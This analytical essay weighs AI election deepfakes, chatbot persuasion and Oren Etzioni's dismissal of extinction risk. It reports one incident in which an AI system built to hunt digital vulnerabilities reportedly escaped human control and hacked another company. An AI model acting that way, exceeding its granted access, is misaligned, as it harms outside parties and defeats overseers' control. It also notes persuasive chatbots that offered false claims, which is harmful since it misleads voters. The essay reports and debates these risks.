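Deepfakes can also do damage without fooling anyone, because people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The advantage they gain by doing so is called the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was an AI fabrication. Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt that AI has done much to increase political misinformation, count the liar's dividend among AI's real dangers.

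The best experimental evidence is mixed. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) told more than 15,000 Americans about real political scandals, then showed some of them a denial in which the politician called the story misinformation. The denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal in text, but it did not reliably help when they had seen video. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake videos were still rare. The excuse may work better for video after a campaign full of AI ads, but nobody has shown that it does.

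In September 2026, the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 1,568 likely voters and found that 66 percent were very concerned that deepfakes could change how other people vote. Only 33 percent were as concerned about their own vote. People who think everyone else is being fooled have a reason to distrust a recording they find inconvenient, or an election result. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios for *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans were already losing faith in institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI was making this worse. If he is right, some of the harm Etzioni feared could occur even if no single fake decides a race.

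### Etzioni's labelling rule

In his October column, Etzioni proposed that a political ad must carry a plain-language label or not air if the person shown did not agree to it. This rule is simpler to apply than one that depends on detecting AI or proving a motive, because a campaign knows whether its opponent agreed to appear in a synthetic video. A candidate who clones his own voice because he has laryngitis would not need a label.

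No federal rule specifically covers political ads made with AI. More than 30 states had passed some kind of law by June 2026, most commonly requiring disclaimers, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. Texas makes some deepfakes a crime, but only if someone publishes them within 30 days of an election with intent to deceive, KEYT reported. The deepfake of Talarico singing was circulating in June, well before that period began for the November election. The *AI Ads Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill introduced in July, would extend an existing ban on fraudulently claiming to speak for another campaign, but it would probably do nothing about an attack ad that names its real sponsor.

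The main objection to Etzioni's rule is that it restricts political speech, including satire, which the First Amendment strongly protects. Political cartoonists, for example, have never needed the consent of the politicians they draw. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law on deceptive election deepfakes after the maker of a parody Harris ad sued. Earlier in the case, the judge had observed that the required label would have filled the parody's entire screen. But he let stand a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio, so a short label might survive. The option of keeping an ad off the air conflicts with federal law, which forbids broadcasters to censor candidates' own ads. Unless Congress changed that law, the rule would bind only outside groups and other media.

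A label also has practical limits. The picture at the top of Etzioni's column includes a frame from an ad against Talarico with its "AI Generated" label circled, presumably because viewers could easily miss it. Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that even a label people notice and believe would not fully undo the impression a fake makes. Cheap fakes made by cutting real footage might escape a labeling rule. The rule is still sensible for paid ads, since it would give viewers accurate information with little burden on campaigns, but anonymous forgers would ignore it. Voters seem ready for something stricter, as 95 percent in the consultants' survey said it was unacceptable to fabricate a video of an opponent saying something they never said.

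### Chatbots as persuaders

Conversations with AI may influence voters more than anything they watch. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Harris or Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video ads measured in earlier presidential elections, while the pro-Trump one moved Harris voters by about 1.5 points. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The chatbots persuaded mainly by offering factual claims and evidence, some of it false. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods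 that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Both teams recruited their participants, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Only 8 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, and Bode and Groome report that people ask chatbots for political facts much more often than for advice on whom to support.

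## Is disinformation more urgent than extinction risk?

While warning about deepfakes, Etzioni also told people not to fear AI itself. He has argued since at least 2014 that the public worries too much about extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. A forum thread about his views, *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, points out that he had already co-written a widely read paper on long-term AI safety in 1994.

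In 2014 Etzioni replied to warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking by writing that the popular dystopian picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", a passage reproduced in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). In his view, software can get better at solving problems without acquiring purposes of its own, just as a calculator does not start making its own calculations. He also thought the technology was too primitive to worry about, since programs at the time could not pass fourth-grade science tests. In an interview for Xconomy's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart*, he said human-level intelligence would not arrive "even in 20 years".

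In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Etzioni told The New York Times that "hypothetical" was "such a polite way of phrasing" what he thought of talk about extinction. The Oman Observer also ran the article, under the title *How could AI destroy humanity?* Six months later Etzioni said he was "completely terrified" of deepfakes.

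The ranking of disinformation above extinction comes from comparing separate statements like these. Etzioni did rank dangers explicitly in a 2020 article, where he called "AI eschatology" (talk of an AI apocalypse) a distraction from existing issues. He listed those issues as discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring, and AI's effect on employment, but did not mention disinformation.

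Etzioni's 2026 columns still concentrate on present harms. In August, Etzioni (2026), in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, agreed with Gates that AI was displacing young workers first. Two months later, in *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*, Etzioni (2026) described a debate with Tegmark, an MIT physicist who takes extinction risk seriously, in which they argued about an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), a system trained to look for digital vulnerabilities had escaped human control and hacked another company. Etzioni reported that he and Tegmark disagreed about whether the AI had gone rogue or people had made a mistake, but agreed that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves and that an AI system should have no more access than its task requires.

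Etzioni presumably favored the human error explanation, which fits his older views better, but it isn't very reassuring. If a system hacks a company because someone gave it a badly framed task and too much access, it has still done something nobody wanted, without needing any purposes of its own. That makes the comparison with a calculator look weaker.

### The 2016 survey and the reply to it

Etzioni's best-known evidence against the worry about extinction was a survey he published in *MIT Technology Review* in 2016, in response to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, when they thought AI would far exceed humans at almost everything. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows answered, a response rate of 41 percent. Nobody chose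 the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell first objected, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that Etzioni's survey did not ask whether AI was a threat. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised that this was taken to mean he saw no danger. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the danger directly. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or catastrophic. This is better evidence of what experts feared, although "on balance bad" covers much milder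 outcomes than extinction.

Dafoe and Russell's more important argument was that a distant risk still needs attention now if it takes a long time to prepare for. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already made the same argument, estimating that making smarter-than-human AI safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination.

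The best answer to this is that early work may be wasted. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that there are more unknowns the further ahead we forecast, which makes detailed planning impractical. Someone working on AI safety in 1990 would not have been studying large language models. That is a reason to prefer research likely to stay useful, but hardly a reason to do none, and Richards and colleagues do not want such research to stop.

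In his reply, dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni did not address the point about preparation. He apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed what he saw as agreement that claims about AI risk need data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On the remaining differences, he wrote that "time will tell". The ten-year period in his survey has ended, and AI does not yet far exceed humans at almost everything, so his respondents were right about that period. The 25-year period runs until 2041.

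### The canaries at the end of 2026

In his 2020 article, also in *MIT Technology Review*, Etzioni proposed replacing speculation with something people could observe. He used the word "canary" for an AI achievement that would give early warning of human-level AI, after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the article in full. Etzioni named four canaries:

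- AI that formulates its own learning problems, as a person does who decides to learn to drive, notices a weakness at parallel parking and practises it
- self-driving cars that drive as well as people
- AI doctors that can interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues
- an assistant such as Amazon's Alexa that can hold "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic"

He thought none of these was close. When one of them did "collapse", he wrote, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. Until then, he agreed with Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

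AI has plainly set off the dialogue canary, one of Etzioni's warning signs. In 2020 he told Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what to do, and Alexa could not answer. Four years later, chatbots were arguing about presidential candidates well enough to shift some voters' views.

AI has nearly mastered driving too. Waymo sells driverless rides in several American cities, and its own safety analyses have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Etzioni had worried about unusual situations, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street, and these still cause problems. Waymo has recalled its software more than once, including in December 2025, after its cars drove past stopped school buses.

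The evidence on doctors is more limited. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Google's research system AMIE made more accurate diagnoses than primary care doctors did in text conversations with actors playing patients. Interviewing and diagnosing were a large part of what Etzioni asked for. But diagnosing actors with scripted illnesses is easier than treating patients in a clinic, where a doctor also has to examine people and handle whatever problems they have.

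AI that sets its own learning problems matters most for extinction risk, because it could help build its successor. AI already does some of that work. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to write and test programs. The company reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to cut Gemini's training time by about 1 percent. But people had chosen the problem and written the test that scored each attempt. Framing the problem is the part of learning that Etzioni said machines could not do, so AlphaEvolve by itself does not meet his standard.

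By Etzioni's own rule, then, Ng's remark about Mars no longer holds. The LessWrong critic saw a contradiction in expecting these achievements to give enough warning: if they mean that human-level AI is close, they cannot also guarantee ample time to prepare for it. Writing as COVID-19 was spreading, the critic compared Etzioni's advice to refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic had broken out.

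A warning also helps only if people recognise it. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician, and concluded that there was still plenty of time. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, which sped up one step of AI training. That is far from doing a researcher's whole job, but the example suggests that informed people can disagree for a long time about whether a warning sign has appeared, leaving less time to prepare.

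Etzioni could still be right, because human-level AI may be far off even after several canaries have collapsed. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier also expected new dangers to be visible "long before they get here". And the International AI Safety Report found in 2026 that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition, which is part of the problem. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes asking experts to map which milestones lead to which others. Such a map might show that automated research reveals far more about human-level AI than driverless taxis do.

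### The case for putting present harms first

Etzioni mostly dismissed extinction risk without arguing for how it should rank against other risks. Others made that argument more carefully. The strongest version is *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), by the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI educator Jeremy Howard and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who later co-wrote the study of 78 election deepfakes. They accepted that some future AI might go rogue and wipe out humanity, but denied that preventing this should come first.

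Lazar and colleagues argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do any harm a rogue AI might do, and could do it much sooner. In their view, AI systems already do concentrated harm, and governments and companies can use them to gain wealth and power at other people's expense. Society can act on these problems now, and it has little reason to trust its ability to control future AI if it neglects the AI it already has. They also suspected that regulation aimed at rogue AI would entrench the companies whose leaders were asking for it.

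They then put a dilemma to the signatories of the extinction statement. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories thought the danger depended on a major scientific advance that nobody could predict, they should give more weight to more urgent risks.

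The dilemma leaves out people who think disaster is unlikely in any given year but still want to start work on preventing it, as many of the signatories probably did. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who signed the statement, told The New York Times that current systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk, but that there was "too much uncertainty" about the next one to five years. Lazar and colleagues make a stronger argument about institutions. Independent inspection of AI companies, for example, would help with present abuses and would also be needed if the systems became much more dangerous.

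Their argument gives Etzioni only limited support, because it ranks present harms above extinction but does not mention disinformation. Someone could accept all of it and still rank election deepfakes well below job losses or surveillance, especially after Narayanan's own study found that AI had made little difference to political deception in 2024. Narayanan has since moved further from the extinction debate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without resembling a separate species.

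### What the sums can and cannot settle

Extinction is speculative, as people who put disinformation first often say, but it could still deserve priority because a small chance of an enormous loss can matter more than a smaller loss that is likely. The usual way to compare them is by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the harm.

The probabilities in this illustration are invented. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million lives. Other assumptions give very different results:

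| Assumed chance of extinction | Expected loss of life |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 8,000 |

Someone who accepts the estimate in the bottom row could reasonably worry more about disinformation, which can damage a whole country's politics even if it kills nobody. That ranking would be very hard to defend using the top row's estimate. To put disinformation first, Etzioni needs either a low enough estimate of extinction risk or a reason to reject this kind of calculation.

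In 2020 he gave a reason to reject them, calling it "a silly argument" to plan for very unlikely events because their consequences would be profound. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because hell would be infinitely bad. Richards and colleagues make the same comparison. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, is infinite, so the wager can justify almost anything. But 8 billion deaths is finite, and the table shows that the result changes a great deal with the probability. The objection is stronger against people who also count the trillions who might live in the future, since with numbers that large the expected harm can be huge even if the probability is tiny.

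A better objection is that nobody knows which row to believe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that AI researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far higher, but it also carried the reply that such people are "just giving you their gut feeling". Surveys don't solve this. In a large poll by AI Impacts, half the researchers put the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5 percent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association whose fellows Etzioni surveyed, objected that the wording of the question promoted the idea, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. There are no past AI extinctions from which to calculate a rate, so the probability is a guess, and so is any figure reached by multiplying it by 8 billion.

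This is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, including a very low one. If nobody can justify an estimate of 10 percent, nobody can justify one in a million either, and Etzioni needs a figure close to that to dismiss extinction risk. He reasoned differently about deepfakes, admitting that he did not know the chance of serious interference but still wanting society to prepare. There is more evidence for the deepfake threat, since forgers have already tried deepfakes on voters, whereas no AI has come near to killing everyone. That difference justifies giving extinction a lower probability, but not leaving it out of the comparison.

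An expected loss also measures only how bad a danger is, not how much good people can do by working on it. A programme that cut a 0.1 percent chance of extinction by a tenth would save 800,000 lives in expectation, but working on the risk saves no lives if nobody knows how to reduce it. Lazar and colleagues' remark that society can act on present harms now is most persuasive as a claim about where effort achieves something.

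### Whether extinction warnings distract people

By using the word "distraction," Etzioni also makes the factual claim that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. Richards and colleagues make this case most fully, and they include disinformation among the harms that might be neglected. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, and that researchers and the public can attend to only so much. Some rules could also conflict. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly might slow down a rogue system but also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies.

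In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the part of this claim that concerns the public. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

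This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that one worry simply pushes out the other. But people in the experiments read only a few headlines, not months of news coverage. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher's resignation post set off what Axios called an online panic about extinction. Most of the likely voters in the political consultants' survey that month were still very concerned about deepfakes swaying other people. That fits the experiments, though a single poll cannot show how worried voters would have been without the panic.

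The experiments also did not measure what legislators and funders do, though the limits Richards and colleagues describe are tightest for them. A committee that spends a month on one AI bill cannot use that month for another. How much this matters depends on the bills. Etzioni and Tegmark agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need. That rule would reduce the damage from careless companies as well as rogue systems, but it would do nothing about deepfakes in attack ads, which need a separate law.
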